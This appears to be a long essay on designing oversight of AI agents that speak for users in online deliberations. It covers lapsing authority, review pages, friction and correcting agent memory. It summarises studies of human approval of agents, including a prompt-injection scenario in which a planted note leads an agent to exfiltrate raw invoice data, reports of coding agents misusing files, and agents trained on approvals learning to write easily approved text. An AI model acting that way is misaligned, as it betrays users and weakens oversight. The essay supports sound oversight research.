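A flat fee per review pays people more for approving opinions without reading them. At $0.50 per review, someone who spends a minute reading each opinion earns $30 an hour, while someone who approves one every five seconds earns $360. A platform could instead pay users for catching errors it has planted among the review items. This rewards attention, but it can't show whether users answer honestly about their own views. Any payment also gives people a reason to open several accounts, and Low and Duys list multiple agents per person as a way to manipulate the result.

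A badge for completing 50 reviews has the same flaw as a flat fee. Public recognition works better when other people can judge the quality of the work. LiquidFeedback is software that lets members of an organisation vote directly or delegate their vote to another member. Members can see how a delegate has acted before trusting them, and the software's developers, Behrens, Kistner and colleagues, expect them to choose delegates by that record (*The Temporal Dimension in the Analysis of Liquid Democracy Delegation Graphs*, 2021). But other people can't judge whether a user's correction reflects what that user thinks, so public recognition for corrections can reward only their number.

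### Three ways to treat silence

When a user has been away for months and has neither approved nor rejected the agent's recent work, the platform has to decide how much authority the agent keeps. The agent can keep full authority to deliberate and vote, abstain on subjects the user hasn't discussed recently, or lose its authority on every subject until the user renews it.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, define the right to act through an AI agent as one that the user can revoke. But revocation protects only users who come back to do it, whereas authority that expires automatically also protects those who forget.

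Habermolt comes closest to full authority, because its agents judge whether their memory covers a subject, not how old it is.

### Votes that stop counting

LiquidFeedback is a working example of a lapse. According to the comments in Public Software Group's *liquid_feedback_core* (2014), the software marks members as inactive after a set period without activity and then stops counting their votes and support. The comments don't cover delegations here, but because a delegation passes on a member's vote, an inactive member's delegation presumably stops counting too. The software can also require members to confirm their standing delegations before they finish logging in.

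The inactivity rule shows that a member is still around, but only the confirmation shows that they still want the same delegate. A deliberation platform needs the confirmation more, because someone can visit to read a result without looking at anything their agent wrote. The platform also has to separate the user's activity from the agent's. If the agent's scheduled visits count as account activity, the agent will renew its own authority indefinitely.

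Other groups use different triggers. *Create a category for inactive charter members* (Tzotsos, 2025), a motion posted on the decision-making website Loomio and passed in February 2025, applies to members who missed the last three elections. They must update their profile and contact details and show some activity before they can vote again. Because the rule counts missed elections instead of months, nobody loses their vote during a period without elections. *Self-Managing Communities* (Clarke, 2026) describes a chat system, River, that drops people without recent messages from the member list and restores them automatically when they post. This makes renewal almost effortless, but also poor evidence that someone has checked anything.

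The code and the motion show what the rules are, but not how many people lost their votes or came back to recover them. If a LiquidFeedback delegate doesn't vote, the votes delegated to them go unused. Some researchers have looked for ways to have software rescue such votes. Behrens and colleagues object that members should notice the inactive delegate and choose another, and that an automatic rescue might stop them from learning to do so.

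Abstention can help bring users back to a deliberation platform, because an agent that always has an answer leaves no gap for them to notice. A message such as "Your agent stayed out of the housing debate because you last discussed housing a year ago" gives the user something specific to fix. The argument is weaker for people who never check on their agent, since they won't notice the gap.

LiquidFeedback also lets members vote on an issue without cancelling their delegation, which the software suspends only for that vote. *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (Grossi and Nitsche, 2025) models this by assuming that each member votes directly half the time. A delegate whom 100 members have chosen directly would then cast 51 votes on average, one of their own and 50 for the members who didn't vote. If only 10% of members voted directly, the delegate would cast 91. The suspension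 therefore limits a delegate's power only when members vote, much as Habermolt's correction tools limit errors only when users return.

The suspension is still worth copying. When users write an opinion themselves, the platform should stop the agent from revising that opinion at its next scheduled visit.

### Permissions that expire

Android phones withdraw permissions from apps that their owners no longer use. An app can lose access to data such as location, contacts and photos if nobody has opened it for at least three months, according to 9to5Google. Android Central's *Google's permissions auto-reset feature is coming to older Android phones* notes that the owner must then grant the permissions again. Visontay and Jiang (2021), in *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices*, announced that Google would extend the feature from Android 11 to phones running versions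 as old as Android 6. They gave no figures on how many permissions it removed or how many people restored them.

A reset usually does little harm, because the user wasn't using the app. An agent is different because it is meant to work while the user is away. Google lets apps that work mainly in the background ask users to turn the reset off. A deliberation platform could similarly let users choose a longer period before the agent's authority lapses. It should ask them directly, because treating the original sign-up as consent would exempt every agent from the default period.

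Access reviews show the problems that can arise when people must keep renewing permissions. For *To Authorize or Not Authorize* (2014), Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov interviewed people involved in these reviews, who described problems with the reviews' scale, technical complexity and frequency. The researchers then tested a new interface with 340 participants. It made reviewing more efficient in five of seven tasks, but improved accuracy in only one and reduced it in another. A SecurityWeek opinion columnist complains that some companies disable the "select all" button to slow down managers who would otherwise approve everything at once.

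In Baumer and colleagues' experiment, changing the default answer affected how many permissions students removed but did not make their decisions significantly more accurate. Half of the 160 permissions were excessive. Students removed 77 on average when "reject" was already selected, 66 when "accept" was, and 68 when neither was. All of these students submitted a review, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people never respond. It does suggest that a renewal page with "keep my agent" already selected would collect many renewals from people who hadn't checked their agent's opinions.

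### Whose views count when ten users return

Suppose 100 users have agents in a deliberation about a proposal. Ten return and correct any errors, and eight of those ten support the proposal. Of the 90 who stay away, 30 have discussed the subject with their agents recently, and 12 of those 30 support it. Of the 60 who have not, 24 support it, which brings true support to 44%.

Assume that agents with recent information are right. The agents of the other 60 are partly guessing, and the language model they share leans towards the proposal. They correctly represent all 24 supporters but describe half of the 36 opponents as supporters. The platform would then report:

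| Rule for silent users | Opinions counted | Confirmed by the user | Reported support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps full authority | 100 | 10 | 62% |
| Agent abstains without a recent basis | 40 | 10 | 50% |
| Authority lapses | 10 | 10 | 80% |

Full authority turns minority support into a majority. The lapse is even less accurate, although it counts only opinions that users have checked, because the ten users who returned favour the proposal much more than everyone else does. Full authority would be as inaccurate as the lapse only if the agents misrepresented all 36 opponents, and it would be more accurate than abstention if they misrepresented fewer than six.

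The result changes if the people who return are typical. If four of the ten supported the proposal, true support would be 40%, and both abstention and lapse would give that figure, while full authority would give 58%. The choice therefore depends on whether the result is distorted more by errors the agents share or by differences between users who return and those who don't. Habermolt's near-identical opinions are a reason to worry about shared errors. Designers would have to measure on their own platform how much returning users differ from the rest.

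### The objection that a lapse silences busy people

Swierczek (2012), in *Transitive Delegations in LiquidFeedback*, says one aim of delegation is to avoid discriminating against people who lack the time or ability to vote on every issue. When a delegation lapses, that discrimination returns. In the example, the lapse excludes the same 90 people from every deliberation, and they are likely to include carers and people who work long hours.

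The objection is strong when agents are accurate, because they give busy people a say they would otherwise lose. It is much weaker when agents guess, because a wrong guess can give a person's vote to the side they oppose. The 18 opponents whom the platform counted as supporters would have been better off with no agent. Low and colleagues warn that people affected by such errors may never find out.

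Advance notice would mean fewer people lose their say by accident. The platform could email users the date their agent will stop speaking for them and quote two of its opinions. The deadline gives users a reason to return, but the platform should ask them to judge at least one opinion before renewing, or the renewals will resemble the worst access reviews. Even so, if notice brought back 20 of the 90 absent users, the other 70 would still lose their say.

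More users stay represented if each agent abstains only on topics its user hasn't recently discussed. A user who has recently discussed housing but not energy still counts in the housing debate, and one short answer about energy is enough to bring the agent into that debate too. But if "recent" means within the past year, the agent of a user who never returns will gradually lapse, abstaining on every topic by the end of that year. The platform can delay this by allowing more time for views that rarely change, such as religious convictions, than for opinions on a bill in the news.

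A platform can also keep counting unconfirmed opinions and report how many there are. In the example, the result could carry the note "100 opinions, 10 confirmed by their users in the past three months", along with the level of support in each group, 80% among confirmed opinions and 60% among the rest. Neither figure is close to the true 44%, so the note doesn't correct the result, but readers would know not to treat it as the considered view of 100 people. The total must include everyone, because a platform that left out lapsed users, as LiquidFeedback's member total leaves out inactive members, could claim that all ten of its participants had confirmed their views.

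An agent's authority can also lapse in stages. If an agent produces five outputs a week and the user stays away for 50 weeks, the user has 250 outputs to check. If the agent stops joining new deliberations and revising old opinions after eight weeks without a visit, the user has 40 to check.

Stopping the agent leaves its rankings in place. This causes a problem on Habermolt, which puts each new candidate statement in the middle of the ranking as a placeholder until the agent moves it. If an agent ranked four statements before it stopped and six more arrive, the platform has chosen the positions of six out of ten. It would be better to stop counting the ranking once most of it consists of placeholders, but keep displaying the user's opinion with its date.

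A sensible default for advisory deliberations is for agents to speak only where they have recent evidence of their users' views, and for the platform to report how many of the opinions users have confirmed. Binding votes justify a stricter rule, because a later correction may not undo the result. The platform could require users to confirm their agent's position on the question before the vote closes, and give those who can't another way to take part, such as naming someone they trust to vote for them.

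## What the review page should show and where it should slow people down

A user who follows the link in a review email still has to notice what is wrong. Take the user whose agent saved her worry about nuclear waste but not her support for nuclear power. Months later, the agent publishes this opinion in a deliberation on energy: "The country should not build new reactors, because nobody has found a safe way to store the waste." Habermolt's risk score would not flag this opinion. If she sees it on the review page anyway, the page has to help her catch the error.

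The revision page that Low and colleagues describe would show her the opinion and the tools for changing it. A careful reader who knows what she thinks needs little more than that, but a hurried one may recognise her worry about waste, feel that the agent has understood her, and approve the opinion.

### What belongs on the page

The page should open with the question under discussion, the agent's full opinion, and when and where it was published. Next to the opinion, it should show the saved memory the agent relied on, in this case "Worried about nuclear waste", saved on 12 March. If the platform has kept the user's interview with her permission, it can add her own sentence, such as "I'm in favour overall, but the waste bothers me." She can then see that the agent left out her overall support. Even without that sentence, she may notice that a worry about waste is a weak basis for opposing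 all new reactors.

The platform should have the agent record its source when it writes the opinion, so that the review page can show the right passage. If the platform asks the language model weeks later, it may get only a plausible guess. Even a source recorded at the time may not be what shaped the opinion, so the page should also link to the whole memory.

The page should then show what happens if she leaves the opinion unchanged. For example, it could show that the agent ranks "No new reactors" first among six candidate statements and has used the same passage in two other energy deliberations. She can then see that the mistake affects more than one paragraph.

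Finally, the page needs a choice for users who haven't made up their minds. Alongside "This is my view", "Change it" and "Withdraw it", a fourth button, "I have no settled view", would let the agent abstain. Busy users also need the "remind me later" button that Almuhimedi and colleagues recommend. The page should not preselect an answer, because defaults swayed the students in Baumer and colleagues' experiment.

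### Prompts that show the command instead of the effect

Many approval prompts for coding agents show the user a command but not what it would do to their files. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 31 of them, such a prompt was one cause.

In one example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace the word "hello" in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched the file again. It could have simply shown the one-word change. The prompt also offered to stop asking about that type of editing command, so a user who accepted would have approved future edits without seeing them. Short commands can be just as uninformative. Approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script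 allows whatever code the script contains.

These reports show how a person can read a whole prompt and still not know what they are approving. They can't show how often prompts are uninformative, because people post about agents when something goes wrong.

An agent's opinion is easier to judge than its ranking because the user can read the opinion and understand it. A list that puts statement C first and statement F ninth means little to someone who hasn't read the statements. The page could instead say, "Your agent prefers closing existing reactors to keeping them open", and link to the two statements, so the user can judge that preference without reading all the candidates.

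Zhong and colleagues also built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user has reviewed them. The user sees a list of files that the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, then accepts or discards the changes. In eight of 11 tests with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the changes remained separate from the real files, so a user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. The tests don't show whether real users would have spotted the three remaining problems.

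Holding back every opinion would defeat the purpose of delegation, but a deliberation platform can hold back details that can't be made private again once published. YoloFS asks before an agent reads sensitive files, such as those containing passwords, because undoing the action later would not make a leaked password secret again. An opinion that mentions the user's illness or immigration status poses the same problem in a deliberation. The agent can publish the argument without that detail and ask the user about it at the next review.

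### A test of the same facts in a different order

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an approval page works better when it explains consequences. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. A malicious note in a document leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a report and then ask to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks harmless, so the request is wrong only because of where the report's contents came from.

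The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. The simplest showed a short description of the action. The second added details such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done.

The last interface contained the same facts as the third, but it linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect just above the buttons: the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice data and would now send it to the auditor. It did not label the request as a violation, so participants still had to compare the effect with the restriction. Each participant made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

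| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Restriction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with the short description, 39 with the log and 29 with the consequence page, which reorganised the information. Switching from the short description to the log therefore accounted for about three quarters of the reduction. After adjustment, the consequence page cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the uncertainty range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the reorganisation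 may have made no difference to safety.

The evidence that organising the facts by consequence saved time is somewhat better than the evidence that it improved accuracy. People decided about five seconds faster than with the log, with a range from almost nothing to 11 seconds. Workload was about the same. A designer who already plans to show the facts therefore has little reason not to organise them this way, even though the gain in accuracy is uncertain.

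The consequence page doubled the decision time compared with the short description, adding about 17 seconds per decision. That hardly matters for one opinion a week, but it would add more than eight minutes to a backlog of 30.

The fuller page also led people to refuse more legitimate requests, which matters more when few requests are unsafe. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 requests are unsafe and people behave as they did in the study. Compared with the short description, the fuller page would prevent about 31 unsafe approvals but cause more than 50 wrong refusals. The number of unsafe approvals prevented would equal the number of wrong refusals added if about 16% of requests were unsafe. On a deliberation platform, a wrong refusal means that a user changes or withdraws an accurate opinion, which is probably less harmful than leaving a false one in place. Still, the added refusals are a reason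 to use the fuller page for doubtful opinions and a simpler one for the rest.

The consequence page did not help people catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps. They approved seven of 30 such unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the consequence page. In a deliberation, an interview answer might become a vague memory, which leads to an opinion, which determines a ranking. A single sentence may not explain a chain like this, so the page could show the steps in order.

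A page that states consequences can get them wrong. Participants in the study saw only accurate statements, but when the researchers tested the software that produces them on 120 violations, it detected 107, missed seven and reported missing evidence for the other six. They therefore argue that the page should link every claim to the record behind it and show where evidence is missing. If the platform can't tell which memory produced the nuclear opinion, the page should say so instead of displaying the nearest match.

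### Fitting the page to the kind of output

Current agents mostly give people the least information about the decisions people make most often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products, 15 of which ask for approval while the agent works. Some prompts ask little more than whether to allow the action, and others show the raw command. More informative layouts show file changes beside the original, lay out a whole plan, or give an expandable summary. Products tend to use these layouts for file edits and plans, but show a line of raw text for requests to run a command, which are much more common.

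The survey relied on public documentation and did not measure which layouts lead to better decisions, so it is mainly useful here as a list of options. An expandable summary suits a deliberation opinion well because the user can read four sentences and open the memory passage only if something looks odd.

A review page that opens with a complete history of the agent's activity would overwhelm the user. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use two commercial agents to plan holidays, make slides and decide how to spend a personal development budget. Participants were generally impressed, but one of their main difficulties was that the agents communicated an overwhelming amount.

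Wang and colleagues also describe prompts with an "always allow" button, which spares users further questions but permanently widens what the agent may do. Few of the products let users narrow those permissions again. A similar button on a review page, such as "Always let my agent speak on energy", would tempt someone who wants to finish quickly. It would be safer to keep that choice in the settings, away from the approve button, and give it an end date.

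*AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) describes software that gives each kind of output its own review page. An email appears with the message it answers, and the user can change one paragraph at a time. A plan appears as one card per step, and the user can edit or reorder the cards. Another page shows proposed additions to the agent's memory before the agent saves them.

In the nuclear example, this last page would have shown the user "Worried about nuclear waste" at the end of the interview, and she could have added that she supports nuclear power before the agent wrote any opinions.

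Zhuang and colleagues demonstrated AgentClick with three worked examples. Without a controlled study, these show that the pages work but not that people catch more errors with them. In one example, a user opened the review page on a phone, edited a paragraph of an email and approved it, and the agent on a remote server then sent it. Many people will open a review email on a phone, so the page has to work on phones first.

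With separate pages, Habermolt would show each opinion next to its source, each ranking as a few revealing comparisons, and each memory entry with examples of what the agent has written from it. It should also show the user which positions in a ranking are placeholders.

### Asking for the user's own view first

All these layouts let the user read the agent's opinion before she has thought about the question. Her answer may then move towards the agent's, as happened to some of Fell's participants. A designer can counter this with friction, meaning any step that makes an action slower or harder. Friction is usually accidental, like having to reset a forgotten password, but a platform can add it on purpose to make people think.

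In an influential early experiment on deliberate friction, *To trust or to think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt automatic acceptance of an AI's advice, for example by making people commit to an answer before they see the advice. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), these designs reduced overreliance more dependably than explanations did. But people disliked them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that users often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes the same trade-off between reducing overreliance and keeping users satisfied.

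A review page could ask for the user's view first, with a single tap to answer. The page shows the question "Should the country build new reactors?" with answers from "definitely yes" to "definitely no". It reveals what the agent said only after she answers. If she chose "probably yes", she can easily see that the agent contradicted her. Even if she closes the page then, the platform has a recent answer in her own words or close to them.

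Her quick answer shouldn't automatically replace the agent's opinion. She may have thought more carefully during the interview, or understood the question differently. The page should show her both and have her choose which to keep.

Later tests suggest that whether friction helps depends heavily on the task and the person. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients might become violent, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. On a review page, the users who most need a push to think may therefore benefit least from it. But the study's participants had to make a difficult judgement about someone else, whereas a deliberation user only has to say what she thinks.

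A review page can also slow people down by asking them a question about the agent's reasoning. Ghosh and colleagues gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider how the result would change if an important step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most and didn't increase mental effort. Combining the two questions seemed to add nothing and may have made things worse.

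Participants still thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so a platform that chose questions by user preference would have picked the weaker one. For the nuclear opinion, the better question might be, "This opinion assumes that waste matters more to you than the benefits of nuclear power. Is that right?" It points to the doubtful step without stating that the agent got it wrong.

Requiring users to write a reason is more demanding. Asking for one only with corrections discourages users from making them, and asking only with approvals pushes users to change opinions that were accurate. The page should require a reason for both or for neither. Even then, many people will type "fine" to get past the box, so a specific question is probably a better use of their time.

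The simplest form of friction is a delay. The page could keep its buttons inactive for five seconds to give the user time to read. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes earlier work in which too little friction left people skimming and too much burdened them needlessly. A short delay may stop reflexive approvals, but it doesn't make the user read, since she can spend the five seconds in another tab. Having to commit to an answer at least requires her to think about the question.

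### Warnings that stop looking like warnings

People can get used to friction as well. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, which found that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when they resemble familiar boilerplate. If every opinion on the review page carries the same yellow box saying "Please check carefully", people soon stop noticing it.

It makes sense to keep a warning's layout the same each time and change its question to suit the topic. For example, the question could be about waste when the topic is nuclear power and about rent when it is housing. Changing the warning's appearance may attract a glance, but the user still learns nothing unless the content changes too. Moving the buttons would be worse, because people who remember where "approve" used to be may press the wrong one.

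Experience with web browsers also suggests showing fewer warnings. Wang and colleagues describe how researchers improved compliance with browser security warnings by simplifying the language, showing fewer warnings and making safe choices automatic. Because the researchers changed several things together, the improvement can't be attributed to appearance alone. The safest inference for a review page is that a distinctive warning should appear only when the platform has a specific reason for it, such as a conflict between the opinion and the user's latest answer.

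### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem is more fundamental than badly designed prompts, because overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. The more work an agent does, the less its user practises that work or follows what is happening. When the agent eventually makes a serious mistake, the user is poorly prepared to notice or fix it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

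Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which tired users approve more and examine less, and if developers treat those approvals as a sign of quality, they may train agents to produce work that is easy to approve. On a deliberation platform, an agent trained this way might learn to write that "energy policy should balance safety and cost". Supporters and opponents of nuclear power would both approve that statement, even though it wouldn't represent either group's views.

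Much of their evidence concerns people who use AI heavily for work such as coding or writing. They cite research on loss of skill and vigilance, accounts from programmers who find supervision mind-numbing, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity among people who wrote essays with a language model. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that review comments fell 28% as approvals of agents' code rose, which suggests that scrutiny is declining in practice, although some of the drop may reflect justified trust.

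It is unclear how far this applies to someone who reviews one opinion a week, since she hardly tires and doesn't lose a professional skill. She might, however, lose the habit of working out her own position. If she never has to say what she thinks about nuclear power, she may have no clear view to compare with her agent's, and the agent's opinion then becomes the easiest one to adopt. None of the studies in this section tests this over months or years, but it is another reason to ask for her view first.

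Mitchell and colleagues respond to three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine's user still evaluates the results and decides how to act, while an agent's user has to authorise a long series of actions she can barely follow. They also doubt that people can adapt fast enough, given how quickly agents are changing. Their reply explains why supervising agents is harder, but it doesn't show that the decline will last, which would take long-term studies.

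They partly agree with another objection, that better tools and more transparency will solve the problem. But they argue that explanations still depend on the attention and judgement that heavy use erodes, and that no interface can relieve a worker who has approved actions all day. Hossain and colleagues' results partly support both sides. Better information more than halved unsafe approvals, but people using the best page still approved nearly a quarter of unsafe actions.

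The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers align agents with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown such alignment is achievable, and that training on users' approval can reward the habits that weaken oversight. In deliberation, even a perfectly aligned agent would have to check whether its user had changed her mind.

Their remedies include adding friction, such as having reviewers record their own view first and answer questions at important moments. They also suggest planting known errors to test reviewers' attention, and having people take breaks or share the work. A user can't share the job of saying what she believes, so a deliberation platform has to protect her attention mainly by asking for less of it.

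### An easy way in, and friction for the few items that matter

Friction makes each review more careful but may make users less likely to return. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems that reduce their overreliance. Participants in an experiment usually finish even if the page irritates them, but a platform's users can ignore the next email.

An invented example shows how these effects interact. Suppose a platform emails 100 users, and each one who returns sees five opinions, each with a 20% chance of misrepresenting the user. An error in the most important opinion would do 10 units of harm, and an error in any of the others would do one. Users correct 40% of errors without friction and 70% with it. Once users know what to expect, 20 of the 100 return if there is no friction, 18 if it applies only to the most important opinion, and 10 if it applies to all five.

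| Where the platform adds friction | Users who return | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 20 | 22.4 |
| On all five opinions | 10 | 19.6 |
| On the important opinion only | 18 | 31.0 |

Adding friction to all five opinions prevents less harm than adding none, even though each reviewer catches far more errors. Adding it only to the important opinion prevents the most harm. Friction on all five would do better only if at least 16 users still returned. The real numbers will differ, but the platform can estimate them by randomly assigning users to different versions of the page and following them for several months.

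The direct link in the email should work without a password so that the page is easy to reach. Anyone who has the email may then be able to see or change the user's views, so the platform should require a login before showing the full memory or allowing larger changes. The user should be able to read an ordinary opinion, answer with one tap and leave. She can open the source and the consequences if she wants them, and the page should tell her when she has finished.

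The page should slow people down only on the few items where a mistake would do serious harm or be hard to undo, such as a binding vote, a private detail, or a memory passage that supports many opinions. One such item per visit is a sensible starting limit. The platform should choose that item by expected harm. If it chooses based on how quickly the user has been approving, people will learn that they can get an easier page by reading slowly.

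Asking for the user's view first also affects the email, because a subject line that states the agent's claim reveals it before she reaches the page. The platform can keep such subject lines for ordinary opinions and send only the question for important ones. The subject line of the nuclear email would then be "Should the country build new reactors?" If the user taps "probably yes" and closes the page when she sees that her agent said no, the platform still has a record of the conflict and can stop counting the agent's opinion until she decides between the two answers.

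## Correcting the agent and making the correction last

The user who supports nuclear power has noticed that her agent argued against it. She can change that opinion in a minute or two. But the same mistake may have affected the agent's memory, its ranking of the candidate statements, and other opinions it has already published, and her correction will last only if it reaches all of them.

### Four ways to respond to an output

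A review page can offer four responses, which differ in how much work they take and how much the platform learns from them.

| Response | What the user does | What the platform learns |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Presses a button | The user let the text stand, perhaps without reading it |
| Edit by hand | Types the new wording | The wording the user wants, but not the reason |
| Tell the agent what is wrong | Writes a sentence, then checks the rewrite | The reason, in the user's own words |
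| Withdraw | Presses a button | The user objects to something |

An opinion stops misrepresenting users as soon as they withdraw it, so withdrawal suits someone in a hurry, provided that the platform asks at the next visit what was wrong. Editing by hand works best for small changes, such as replacing "always" with "usually", but writing a new argument on a phone is tedious. Users can instead tell the agent what is wrong and let it write the new text, but they have to check that text because it may contain a new mistake.

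Users can also correct the memory directly, which saves the most work when one entry has caused several errors. After examining 22 agent systems, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) argued in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* that regulators should require memory that users can inspect and edit. They also want to stop developers from burying these controls in a settings menu. If the review page shows the memory beside the opinion, the controls can go there too.

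### What Habermolt's users objected to

On Habermolt, users leave a record of their reasons only when they tell the agent what is wrong. Low and colleagues found 15 of these critiques in 12 interactions, where an interaction is one user's work on one deliberation. Ten interactions had one critique, one had two and one had three. Nine interactions ended with a saved revision. In the other three, the user gave up without saving anything.

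About half of the critiques followed the researchers' one-time email, for which they had hand-selected outputs that seemed likely to misrepresent the user. The record therefore can't show how often agents make these mistakes or how often users would object unprompted, but it does show what can go wrong.

Some users thought their agents' claims were too strong. One changed a description of AI from "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure", and "always expose" became "generally expose", with narrow exceptions for national security. Other users objected that the agent had left out considerations they cared about. One agent supported proprietary AI models on safety grounds, but its user also wanted open-source models, released after a delay. The last kind of complaint was about register, as when one user couldn't understand a passage of expert prose and asked for something simpler.

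Habermolt's rules against hedging and presenting both sides may have caused the overstatements and omissions, by making agents drop qualifications their users would have kept. Low and colleagues don't draw this connection, and their data can't confirm it. The developers could test it by relaxing the rules for a random half of the agents and comparing the complaints. If the rules are the cause, changing them would improve far more opinions than correcting agents one at a time. So a platform should apply each critique to the agent concerned and also look for patterns in critiques from different users.

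The rewrites sometimes failed too. One user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union, and abandoned the interaction after the agent conceded the historical point but still concluded in favour of world government. In two of the nine saved revisions, users had substantially changed the agent's draft themselves, including by adding whole sentences. Users therefore kept the rewrite more or less as the agent wrote it in only seven of the 12 interactions.

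An agent could avoid some of these failures by checking the user's position before rewriting. It might ask, "Do you oppose a world government, or do you support one without central planning?" It would then know whether to change the conclusion or only the argument. The platform also needs a rule for abandoned corrections, because otherwise the original text stays up after the user has objected to it. A safer rule would be to stop counting the opinion and ask the user about it again at the next visit.

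### A mistake by the agent or a change of mind

Habermolt can't distinguish an agent's mistake from a user's change of mind, so Low and colleagues suggest asking users which it was when they revise an opinion, with options such as "my agent got this wrong" and "I have changed my mind". Habermolt would then treat the two cases differently, mainly in what it does with the memory and past opinions.

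In the nuclear example, the agent made the mistake, so the opinions it wrote from the entry about waste never represented the user. The platform should replace the entry and offer to correct every opinion based on it. If a deliberation has already closed, the platform can at least add a note that the opinion misrepresented her. The platform should also ask her to check other entries from the same interview, since the agent may have misunderstood more than one answer.

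Suppose instead that she opposed nuclear power in March but supported it by June. Her agent's opinions were accurate when it wrote them. Open deliberations should receive her new view, because their results are meant to reflect what people think now. Closed ones should keep the old opinion with its date, so that the record still shows what people thought when the group decided. The memory should also keep her old view, marked as a former one. Over time, such records would show how quickly people change their minds on different subjects, which would help the platform decide when to ask them again.

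A platform with only one button would also overcount its agents' errors. If 20 users correct an opinion and 15 of them have changed their minds, the platform would count 20 errors instead of 5.

Users won't always choose the right button. Some will forget what they used to think, and others may have been persuaded by the group's consensus statement without realising it. If the platform has kept the user's interview with her permission, it can show her what she said in it before she chooses. Complaints about register fit neither button, so the page also needs an option such as "right view, wrong wording", which changes the text but not the recorded view.

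### Following one correction through the platform

When the user corrects the opinion on nuclear power, other participants can read the new text immediately. But the platform chooses the winning statement from the agents' rankings, so changing the text alone doesn't change her vote. If her agent still ranks "No new reactors" first, recomputing the winner will give the same result. Low and colleagues report that every agent had exactly one ranking in each deliberation, which they present as further evidence that revision is rare. Habermolt's agents consider the user's opinion when they rank statements, so the platform could have her agent rank them again after each correction and show her which statements moved.

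The agent must then save the correction to its memory. Low and colleagues report that most corrections on Habermolt lead to a memory update. This should improve the agent's future opinions if the agent recorded the correction accurately and uses the new entry.

Users still have to correct old opinions by hand if they rest on the same mistaken basis, so the users who benefit most from delegation also have the most to correct. Low and colleagues note that this problem is mostly hidden for now because so few users revise anything.

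Suppose the agent has written 60 opinions, and 12 of them draw on the entry about nuclear waste. Three of the 12 are still right, because they concern where to store waste that already exists. The other nine argue against nuclear power and need to change. To fix them by hand, the user has to look through all 60, which takes 15 minutes at 15 seconds each. Correcting the nine at two minutes each takes another 18, for a total of 33 minutes. If she works through the list in order and gives up after ten minutes, she will have fixed about three.

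The alternative is to divide the memory into separate entries and link each one to the opinions it shaped, as Low and colleagues recommend. When she corrects the entry, the platform lists the 12 opinions and has the agent draft new versions of the nine that conflict with her view. She spends 20 seconds on each of the 12, or four minutes. Seven of the drafts are right, and she accepts them with a single confirmation. She corrects the other two by hand in another four minutes, so the whole job takes eight minutes instead of 33.

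These times are invented, and even with links, the work grows with the number of opinions. If the agent had written twice as many, with the same proportion based on the faulty entry, she would need 16 minutes with links and 66 without. The single confirmation also makes it easy to approve seven rewrites without reading them, so the page should highlight the changed sentences and ask separately about any opinion in a binding vote. Meanwhile, the platform can stop counting all 12 opinions as soon as she corrects the entry, so that the false ones don't count if she leaves halfway through.

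The links may be incomplete, since an agent can use an entry without recording that it did. An automated check can find some of the missing links. Once the user has corrected the memory, Habermolt's risk score should flag the old opinions as contradicting it. But if the platform presented them only in the weekly email, one at a time, she would need at least nine weeks to review them.

A batch correction can also spread a new mistake to a dozen opinions, so the platform should keep the old versions and let the user undo the whole batch. The agent's memory needs the same protection. In *SemaClaw*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent system that condenses long conversations into summaries. They warn that errors in a summary go unnoticed, compound, and can't be repaired once the original is gone. There is a similar risk when a Habermolt agent reduces an interview to a few lines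 of memory.

### Learning from edits

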